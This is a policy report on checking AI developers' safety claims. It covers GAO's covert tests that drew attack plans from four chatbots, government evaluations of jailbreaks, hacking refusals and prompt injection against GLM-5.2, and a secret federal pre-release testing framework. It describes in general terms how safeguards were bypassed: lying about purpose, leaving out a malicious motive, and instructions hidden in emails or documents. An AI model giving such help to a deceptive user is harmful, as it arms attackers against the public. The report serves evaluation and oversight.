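GAO interviewed officials from all four companies and printed their letters. Anthropic, which makes Claude, accepted that a persistent user who lies about why they are asking can get harmful answers, and wrote that it takes the finding seriously. But according to Mascaro, it wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged "the work that remains." SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, wrote that it works to improve safety with each release.

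Anthropic's complaint about verification has some merit. GAO left the prompts and the name of the platform that produced each plan out of its report, so a developer can't tell from the public text what went wrong or whether it has since fixed the problem. According to ABC News, GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so they had more information than the public. Everyone else has to trust GAO's account, as customers usually have to trust a developer's account.

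The most informative replies concern how many answers were harmful. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and counted three that fell short of its current policy. Walsh described a similar discussion with a company that GAO did not name. Of more than 300 prompts, about a third had received harmless answers, a third refusals, and a third attempts to steer the user toward something less harmful. GAO still got the results it was looking for, but Walsh said of the breakdown, "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" according to FedScoop.

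OpenAI's count and GAO's result can both be right, because they measure different things. Three failures in 325 responses is a rate of about 0.9 percent. If each response had an independent 0.9 percent chance of failing, a user who received 325 of them would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The true chance could be higher, because responses aren't independent and a persistent user learns from each refusal. Several answers that each look acceptable can also be combined into a plan. The failure rate for single responses is therefore weak evidence of whether a persistent user will succeed.

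OpenAI graded its own product against its own policy, while GAO's experts asked whether the information would help an attacker, a question closer to what the public wants to know.

### One success is enough to disprove a claim of perfect refusal

A single usable plan would disprove a claim that a chatbot never helps anyone plan an attack, however many requests it had refused first.

GAO's investigators used the same products as paying customers. The companies didn't know about the tests, so they couldn't watch the accounts more closely or supply a special version. GAO wrote or selected the prompts, and outside experts assessed the plans. The tests meet the standard for verification described in the first chapter, because the developers selected none of the evidence.

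None of the four companies appears to have claimed in its reply to refuse every harmful request. According to FedScoop, Anthropic wrote that it designs its safeguards "on the assumption that any single protection can be defeated" and layers them to improve the odds. GAO's result is consistent with that, but it also shows that in spring 2026 the combined layers on each platform failed at least once to stop a persistent customer with an ordinary account.

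One layer of safeguards is supposed to work after the conversation. In 2024, developers told GAO that they monitor for misuse and restrict violators. In 2026, one company suspended the investigators' account after testing ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after the test, and GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error was responsible, according to Brinsa. A late suspension can't take back a plan the user has already copied, but it might keep the user from getting more help, and a company that notices a serious threat could alert the police.

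### Why the tests can't measure how often safeguards fail

GAO got past the safeguards on all four platforms, but it ran only one test on each, so the results don't show that safeguards always fail. Even if each test were a random sample of such attempts, one success in one attempt gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2.5 to 100 percent for a platform's true failure rate. Pooling the four tests narrows the range to about 40 to 100 percent, but only by assuming that the platforms and scenarios are interchangeable, which they almost certainly are not.

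The investigators' attempts weren't a random sample, and their result is evidence about persistent users. Most chatbot users never ask for an attack plan, and many who do probably give up after the first refusal. The investigators had up to 24 working hours and a professional reason to continue. Although they posed as beginners, they may have been better at this than actual beginners, and a skilled attacker might do better still.

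The design doesn't support a ranking either. GAO tested each platform on only one scenario, so nobody knows how a platform from the bomb scenario would have handled the grid scenario. If Platform A took longer than Platform C, its safeguards might be stronger, or all four companies might guard more closely against questions about explosives. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and the objection is sound when it comes to ranking them. Most readers couldn't rank the companies anyway, because GAO identified the platforms only by letter.

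Measuring a failure rate would take far more work. GAO would have to define the kind of user and the time allowed, make many separate attempts on every platform in both scenarios, and have experts grade the results without knowing which platform produced them. If the true rate were around 10 percent, GAO would need about 216 attempts to estimate it to within four percentage points. At up to 12 hours each, those attempts would take one person roughly 2,600 hours, or more than a year of work, for one platform and one scenario. Covering all four platforms and both scenarios would take about ten person-years.

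Developers could do this more cheaply by automating the attempts and the grading, and they could use their logs to see how real users behave. But they would again be choosing the evidence. An outside evaluator could also automate its attempts, although a developer might suspend its accounts for doing what the test requires.

### Would a search engine have been enough?

GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new," but its auditors were impressed that the platforms combined it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months."

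The difference between hours and months is the most important part of the finding, but it has the weakest support. In its summary of the method, GAO doesn't mention a group that tried the same task with an ordinary search engine. Without such a group, "weeks or months" is an estimate of how long the work would otherwise take, and the tests can't show how much the AI helped.

A proper comparison would be fairly simple to design. GAO could recruit 100 people with no relevant training and give them all a search engine, but give only half of them a chatbot as well. Both groups would get the same amount of time, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which group produced them. If 10 of the 50 people without a chatbot and 30 of the 50 with one produced a viable plan, the chatbot would have raised the success rate from 20 to 60 percent. If the totals were 28 and 30, the chatbot would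 have added little. GAO's result of four successes in four tests is compatible with either outcome.

A chatbot's help can be harmful even when the information it gives is public. Someone searching the web has to find the right pages, reject the wrong ones and fit the rest together, and that effort probably stops some people. GAO argued that AI helps people with less skill overcome these obstacles. Authorities say that gunmen in Florida and Canada have used AI to plan mass shootings, according to ABC News, but those cases don't show whether the attackers would have managed without it.

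Hassan told reporters that a terrorist can log on and "in less than 12 hours walk away with a concrete playbook." GAO's investigators did roughly that in tests in spring 2026. The tests do not show whether a typical terrorist would do as well, or how much longer the same person would need without AI.

### The products have changed since the tests

All four companies told GAO that their products have improved since spring. The results were about seven months old when they became public, and developers update these products often, so a customer can't conclude that today's ChatGPT or Claude would produce the same plan.

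The companies' statements that they have improved their safeguards are also safety claims, made about their own products after an embarrassing result. GAO could check them by repeating the tests. The old prompts would show whether the companies had blocked those particular methods, while new prompts would show whether the safeguards had become stronger in general, which is what matters to the public. If the safeguards were no better than before, repeating the original design would take four accounts, some expert help and less than 12 hours of prompting per platform. If the safeguards on all four platforms worked for the full 24 hours, that would be encouraging, though it wouldn't prove that nobody could get past them.

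Comparing the interviews with the covert tests shows that each reaches different claims:

| Developer's claim | What GAO can learn by asking | What GAO can learn from an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts attack our model before release" | A description of the work, if the developer provides one | Nothing directly |
| "Our chatbot never helps plan an attack" | The developer's policy | The claim is false if the chatbot produces one usable plan |
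| "Our safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts" | The developer's figure and perhaps its method | An estimate, after many attempts that resemble real misuse |
| "We suspend abusive users" | The policy and perhaps the totals | Whether the tester's own account is suspended |
| "We removed dangerous material from the training data" | A general description | Very little, because a refusal can hide what the model knows |

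With an ordinary account, the investigators could see that the chats had been deleted, but the explanation was in the company's records. An outsider would also need those records to tell why a safeguard failed. A filter may have missed a request, flagged it too late, or not been running on that product, and each fault needs a different repair.

GAO ended its report with concluding observations and gave the companies no instructions. It usually follows up through open recommendations to federal agencies, which don't suit a private chatbot. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. Consumer protection or securities law might also apply if a company promised customers more protection than it delivered, but GAO's results are anonymous, so readers can't match a company's promises to its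 plan.

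## The Commerce Department's AI testing center

GAO's investigators tested chatbots through ordinary accounts after the products had gone on sale. Developers have given the Commerce Department's AI testing center more access, letting it test models before release, often with the safeguards reduced or removed. But the center has no power to require testing, so it can test a developer's private models only when the developer agrees.

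### From safety institute to CAISSI

The center is part of NIST, the department's standards agency. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and asked it to help develop standards for testing AI models and authenticating AI-generated content. The institute also tested models itself. NIST's list of the center's updates includes a test of a model before its public release, by the institute and its British counterpart.

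In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new mandate. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security."

The center still tests for dangerous capabilities after the change. Its 2025 mandate directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." The mandate also makes the center industry's main contact in the government and gives it several jobs that have more to do with competition: comparing American AI with that of adversaries, looking for backdoors in foreign systems, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

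Defending American products against foreign regulators can conflict with testing them. If the center found that a leading American model could help someone make a biological weapon, a foreign regulator might well cite the result. The focus on demonstrable risks may also mean the center gives less attention to dangers that are harder to demonstrate, like a model escaping its developer's control, although the words "such as" before its list of risks don't exclude them.

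The renaming in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), changed much less. The mandate on NIST's CAISSI page is the 2025 text with "SI" in place of "AI" and a few small edits.

NIST has also dropped "safety" from the name of the AI Safety Consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organizations that advises on measurement standards. It is now the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, according to FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*.

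### The voluntary agreements

The institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The center has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (now SpaceXAI). The five companies in these announcements include the makers of all four chatbots that GAO tested, but not Meta, which also develops advanced models.

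The center's May announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices' *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes testing before and after release, as well as joint research. It mentions no deadline for submitting a model or penalty for withholding one.

Developers still have reasons to cooperate. Government specialists may know things about weapons that a company can't legally find out by itself, and a record of cooperation may help a company argue against stricter rules. These reasons are weakest when a developer is in a hurry to release a model or expects an embarrassing result.

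The center can test open-weight models without permission, because their developers publish the trained models for anyone to download. The best of these models are Chinese, so the center can test leading Chinese models at any time, but it has to ask American companies for access to their unreleased models.

### How an evaluation runs

Under the agreements, an evaluation starts when a developer gives the center access to a model. By May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. It did not say how many took place before release, when a developer can most easily fix what the testers find.

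Developers train AI models to refuse certain requests and add safeguards around them, such as a filter that scans each request. According to the May announcement, developers frequently give evaluators versions with both kinds of protection reduced or removed. This lets evaluators see information that the model would otherwise refuse to give. They have to test the product again with all the safeguards on to learn whether those safeguards work.

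Some tests may need a secure location, because a realistic question about a chemical weapon can itself contain information that the government wants to keep secret. Under its mandate, the center leads unclassified evaluations, but the agreements also support testing in classified environments. Evaluators from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that the center convenes.

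The developer then decides what to do about the results. One stated aim of the agreements is "voluntary product improvements," so the center can't order the developer to fix weaknesses it finds. The center also has a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

The center does not have to publish its evaluations, and it has published far fewer than 40. NIST's list of updates includes only a handful of reports on particular models, and most of those since June 2025 are about Chinese models. An American developer can therefore truthfully say that the government tested its model even when the public has no way to learn the results.

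### A published evaluation: GLM-5.2

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. NIST (2026) published the center's evaluation on July 17. The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), explains the method in unusual detail.

The evaluators downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers they controlled, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or substitute a special version. They used a compressed copy because Z.ai seemed to serve the same one to its customers. They checked their setup by reproducing two of the scores Z.ai had reported. For the mathematics tests, they also used a prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

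The center tested American models for comparison through the companies' cloud services. For the capability tests, the external filters on these models were off, but the models could still refuse requests as they had been trained to. Some of their scores may therefore be slightly too low, because a model that refused a hacking task got no credit even if it could do it.

These are some of the results, in percent:

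| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in Chrome's code into working attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
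| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The last two tests are too easy to separate the models. All four score above 90 percent, and GLM-5.2's small lead over Opus 4.8 is within the margin of error. The gaps in hacking and programming are much larger.

PortBench, which the center wrote and keeps private, is the most useful test for checking Z.ai's own claims, because public tests can leak into a model's training data and inflate its scores. Z.ai had written that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

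This counts as verification because Z.ai chose none of the evidence. It doesn't quite disprove the claim, since Z.ai compared the models at similar levels of computation and PortBench covers only one kind of programming. But a buyer would be right to trust Z.ai's claim less after reading it.

### Turning many tests into one score

The center also combined the results into a single score for each model, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the chance of success is

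p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is 50 percent. The evaluators look for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. For the overall score, they used 15 sets of tests and 35 models. Because the method estimates how hard each task is, it can compare models that didn't all take the same tests.

On the center's charts, a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance of success at a task, or odds of 1 to 1, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91 percent.

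GLM-5.2 scored close to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so by this measure GLM-5.2 was about six months behind. In a separate calculation for hacking, it scored close to Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

A single score doesn't show how much a model's ability varies between subjects. GLM-5.2 was nearly perfect at school mathematics but solved fewer than half of the hacking puzzles, and only the puzzle results are relevant to someone worried about cyberattacks. The center partly addresses this by scoring hacking separately. It also publishes the underlying results, so readers who disagree with the combined score can ignore it.

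### What the safeguard tests found

For its safeguard tests, the center used the American models with the same protections the public gets. GLM-5.2's most revealing result came from two tests of whether it would help with hacking.

In one test, evaluators sent 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. They also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals, and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak often made its answers less detailed.

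The other test used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which ask a model to build a working attack over up to 300 steps and don't mention a criminal purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused. Its safeguards seem to respond more to how a request is worded than to what the model is doing, so a criminal could avoid a refusal by leaving out the motive. A developer that published only the results of the 30-request test could make the same model look fairly safe.

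GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models the center tested, but much more often than the American ones. The test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct, so a long, useless answer counts against a model as much as a dangerous one.

The center also tested whether outsiders could hijack the model while it worked as an assistant, by hiding instructions in an email, a calendar event or a document. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When software kept generating new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American models.

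GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone who downloads it can remove its refusals. The center therefore describes the misuse results as a lower bound.

### Measuring how much a model helps

GAO's covert tests couldn't show how much the chatbots had helped. Evaluators call this "uplift," meaning how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

On November 24, 2026, the center published draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for public comments by February 22, 2027. The final version could give auditors an agreed standard, which they now lack, for judging a developer's claim that its model adds little to what is already public.

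DualChem is a new test for AI models, with 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, developed it with the center under a February 2025 research agreement, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose the subject. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in advance.

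Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. They were correct about half the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. Even when a model identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

The accuracy figures suggest that a novice who followed a model's chemistry advice would often make mistakes. They can't show how often, or whether the novice would do better with a textbook.

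### Has the center stopped publishing?

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. According to the article, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), Congress began asking in August why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly ended.

By December, the center had either resumed its work or never completely stopped. NIST's list of updates has four entries above the GLM-5.2 assessment. One concerns GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Another concerns a joint exercise with Britain's AI Security Institute, and a third gives advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. The newest is the November draft on uplift. The list gives no dates, so some of the others may also have come out after the AP article.

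A guide to measuring uplift may improve everyone's tests, but a hospital or an investor would still need published results to judge whether a particular American developer's safety claim is true.

The center has some good reasons to withhold results. A detailed account of a weakness can help attackers, and a developer may not share an unreleased model if it expects the results to become public. But the GLM-5.2 assessment shows that the center can publish a model's scores without revealing its private test questions. It could do the same for an American model once the model is on sale.

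### Money and leadership

AP puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Congress allowed NIST up to $10 million for the institute in the 2024 spending law, so funding doesn't seem to have grown with the center's responsibilities. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overhead, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Help from other agencies and from partners such as Scale lets the center do more with its budget, but also makes it more dependent on them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

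The center's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that a department official said Fall's appointment was interim from the outset. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, and officials expected to name a permanent head within weeks. They had still not done so when AP published its article more than three months later.

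A temporary head can keep the tests running, but would find it harder to refuse a developer's request for a delay or to insist on publishing a result the department would prefer to withhold.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, 2026, The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions.

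Two anonymous former officials told AP that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts describe a move toward the White House, but they differ on how formal it is.

Critics told AP they fear for the center's independence. The White House promotes the American AI industry, and the critics worry that it could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes. Supporters of the move argue that the center could gain prominence and perhaps money.

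Both could be right. A small center inside a standards agency is easy to ignore, and developers may take its findings more seriously if the White House does. But being closer to the White House would also make it easier for an inconvenient finding to be dropped.

The center was not very independent to begin with, since Lutnick could change its name and mandate by announcement in 2025. Publishing its methods and scores has been its best protection against political influence, because outsiders can notice when a published test disappears or its results suddenly improve. If the results stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether the White House has influenced them.

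The supporters' argument will be easier to judge than the critics'. The next budget will show whether the center has gained money, but the public may have no way to tell whether the center has softened a finding.

### What an auditor could examine

GAO and the Commerce Department's inspector general can both audit the center. GAO's April 2026 report on AI purchases mentioned the center's plans but didn't assess the quality of its tests.

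In 2026, the inspector general published a report on another NIST program, the National Vulnerability Database, which helps security staff decide which software flaws to fix first. According to FedScoop's summary, unprocessed flaws began to pile up after a contract lapsed in February 2024. In May 2024, NIST promised to clear the backlog by September and set a goal of processing 6,200 flaws a month, although it had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 in June 2024 to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. NIST's leaders admitted that they had no long-term plan for clearing it.

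The report provides little evidence about the quality of the center's evaluations, because processing thousands of software flaws is very different from testing a few dozen AI models. But it shows that the parent agency made a public promise it lacked the capacity to keep, and that its leaders let the problem grow for well over a year. This is a reason to be cautious about official statements on what the center will do with its present budget.

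An audit of the center could start with the 40 evaluations. For each one, auditors could check how long the developer took to provide access and whether the center tested the version that customers later got. They could list the weaknesses that the evaluators found and see which ones the developer fixed before release. They could also compare early drafts of the evaluation with the final text and ask who requested the changes.

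The move toward the White House could make that last check harder, because the inspector general audits the Commerce Department, not the White House. Kratsios's office declined to meet GAO's auditors for their 2025 review of AI requirements. If White House officials ask for changes orally, the center's files may not record why a finding was removed.

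## The 2026 executive order and its unpublished testing framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second way for the federal government to get access to AI models before their public release. CAISI negotiates testing agreements with one developer at a time, but the order called for a single framework open to all developers. The order also gave the main technical decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency. The administration finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but has not published it.

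### What the order provides

Most of the order is about defending computer systems against hackers. Only section 3, which is a few paragraphs long, deals with access to frontier models before their release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

Section 3 directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency) to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in the process.

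President Biden's Order 14110 used a public threshold of 10^26 operations, so developers could tell from their own records whether they had to report, but under the 2026 order they have to ask the government.

The voluntary framework was to work like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners."
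3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

Early access is meant to give defenders a head start. A power company could use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals can use the same model to find them.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. If a developer gave the government access on March 1 and the partners access on March 31, the order would not limit how much longer the public had to wait.

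Government access is subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure terms, and to protections against misuse by insiders. Developers would be unlikely to share an unreleased model without such terms, but the terms could also stop officials from telling the public that a developer's safety claim was wrong. The order does not provide for publishing results.

The benchmark also measures only how well a model can hack, so a model could fall below the threshold and still help someone make a biological weapon. It doesn't measure whether the safeguards on the finished product work. The framework may go further than the order, but outsiders can't check because it is unpublished.

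Section 3(c) provides that "[n]othing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models. It is often described as a ban on mandatory licensing, but it only limits how section 3 can be read. It doesn't stop an agency from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 preserves all the powers that agencies already have.

### The draft withdrawn in May

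Trump had planned to sign an earlier version in May but canceled the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

The clearest change from earlier drafts is the government's preview window, which shrank from 90 days to 30. In the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought the order otherwise looked substantially the same, including parts that companies had complained about.

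Sixty days is a long time in this industry because developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. A model that spent 90 days with the government might lose its lead before it went on sale.

### The "Anthropic order" and the delay of GPT-5.6

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic suspended worldwide access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two of the most advanced models. The directive is separate from Order 14409, though the trade press called it the "Anthropic order." According to the *Complaint* (2026) filed by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of the review framework, the directive rested on an export-control power that the government had never used to control access to an AI model.

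Export controls normally restrict what reaches foreign countries and foreign nationals. A company with millions of users can't check all their nationalities in 90 minutes, which may be why American customers lost access too.

Mythos 5 first became available again to a limited set of trusted partners, whom the government has not named. Commerce lifted all the controls on June 30, after 18 days.

OpenAI had planned to make its GPT-5.6 models generally available on June 26, but at the government's request it released them that day only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, so the request delayed general availability by at least 12 days.

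Both cases came before the framework was complete. They are good evidence of what the administration was willing to do in June, but they can't show how the framework has worked since August.

### A framework in seven pages

On August 3, an official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would discuss it at the White House the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. An official told Axios that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone."

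The framework covers certain closed models, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), and Axios reported that it excludes open models. A developer can shut off a closed model if someone finds a dangerous ability after release, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore more valuable for the open models that the framework excludes.

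By September 9, a coalition from the left and the right was calling for the framework's publication, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The White House had still not released it the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Protect Democracy requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The first release, from the White House science office, was 132 pages long and almost entirely blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) could learn little from it beyond the names of two officials involved.

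Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The government nevertheless refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, it withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter:

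| Record | Date | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | National security, a 2015 cybersecurity law, internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners may have a covered model early | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same 2015 law, confidential business information |

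The first message on the list about trusted partners dates from the day before OpenAI's limited launch and more than a month before the framework was final, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The government also said that the partners' names come from confidential customer lists it had received. Trusted partners may therefore be mostly existing customers of the developer. A rural hospital that buys nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic would have no obvious way to become one, although section 2 of the order directs CISA to help such hospitals get access to covered models where appropriate.

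Protect Democracy had also asked for records showing the legal authority for the framework. The government pointed to the May draft, which includes discussion between the National Cyber Director's office and government lawyers. The index contains nothing else on the subject, though it would be odd if a draft of the order were the only record of the legal basis for a program built on it.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Perhaps the government classified the framework afterward, or the official was speaking imprecisely. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November, and the framework still appears to be unpublished.

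GAO has a better claim to the document than the public does. But the President or the director of OMB may be able to block a GAO lawsuit by issuing a certification, because the government has already cited the exemption for internal deliberations.

### The safety pact and the Super Intelligence Force

In September, Trump asked AI companies to join a voluntary safety pact. On October 4, after meeting the leaders of the largest companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force," according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The force, a White House body, later told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31.

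A company that signs a pact makes another safety claim that someone has to check, this time about what it will do. The auditors could check it if they get access to logs and internal test results, but a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor has some control over how thorough the audit is. It is also unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline, since no statute seems to require the audits.

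### Does it work as a license?

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the liberal Center for American Progress, thinks the framework is voluntary in name only. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto AI model licensing system" and asks which models it covers, who has seen the rules, and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments.

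Conner made the argument at greater length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," Conner wrote. After the government forced Anthropic's models off the market, every other developer had to treat a White House request as a threat. OpenAI accepted a limited launch two weeks later.

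Some people on the right reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the center-right think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the order as an involuntary preapproval regime and cites the same two cases.

The order's text and the events of June and July fit the description of a license to different degrees:

| Feature of a license | Order 14409 | What happened in June and July |
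|---|---|---|
| Companies must apply before release | No, they may offer access | OpenAI showed the government its plans before launch |
| Officials decide whether a release goes ahead | No | The administration reportedly gave OpenAI the "green light" |
| Officials apply a known standard | A secret threshold decides which models are covered, not which may go on sale | None made public |
| Release without approval brings a penalty | No | Commerce acted against two released models, but not openly as a penalty |

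Conner goes too far in calling the June 12 directive a stark contradiction of the order, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorizes, and Commerce used a different power. Conner is more convincing on the practical point that a company deciding whether to cooperate will care more about what the government can do to it than about which law the government would use.

The threat of a shutdown can make a developer cooperate even if a shutdown is unlikely. Suppose a developer expects that cooperating will delay its launch by 12 days, as in OpenAI's case, and that refusing carries a probability *q* of an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's. If a day of shutdown costs *k* times as much as a day of delay, cooperating is cheaper whenever *q* is greater than 12 / (18*k*). If they cost the same, cooperating is cheaper only if a shutdown is more than 67 percent likely. But a sudden shutdown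 also breaks the products that customers have built on the model. If that makes a day of shutdown five times as costly as a day of delay, a 14 percent chance of one is enough to make cooperating cheaper.

The main counterargument, from an analysis in the legal journal Just Security, is that courts would quickly block any attempt at mandatory licensing, because the administration would need a statute to create it lawfully and the order invokes none. But courts can rule only if someone sues, and a developer that agrees to a request has little to sue over. Another company, Legion LegalTech, did sue over the June 12 directive on June 23, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

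"Licensing in practice" is therefore a reasonable name for what happened to OpenAI in June and July. Anthropic's case looks more like a recall, since its models were already on the market. It is unclear whether "licensing in practice" also describes the framework since August. The messages to AI labs show that the government kept approving early users until at least mid-September, but there is no publicly known case of a developer refusing to take part or of officials rejecting a model. If a developer released a covered model without offering access and the government did nothing, Conner's argument would be much weaker.

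The order may still lead to formal licensing. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), says the order could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, similarly says that a mandatory system would need the benchmark anyway. Some bills now in Congress would make approval mandatory.

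Conner objects to one president holding power over model releases in secret. A president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back one company's model while allowing a rival's. Conner doesn't oppose all government power over releases, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure and a right to go to court.

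### What should stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. Attackers who saw its tasks might learn which kinds of hacking the NSA thinks AI can do. A developer that had the tasks could also train its model on them.

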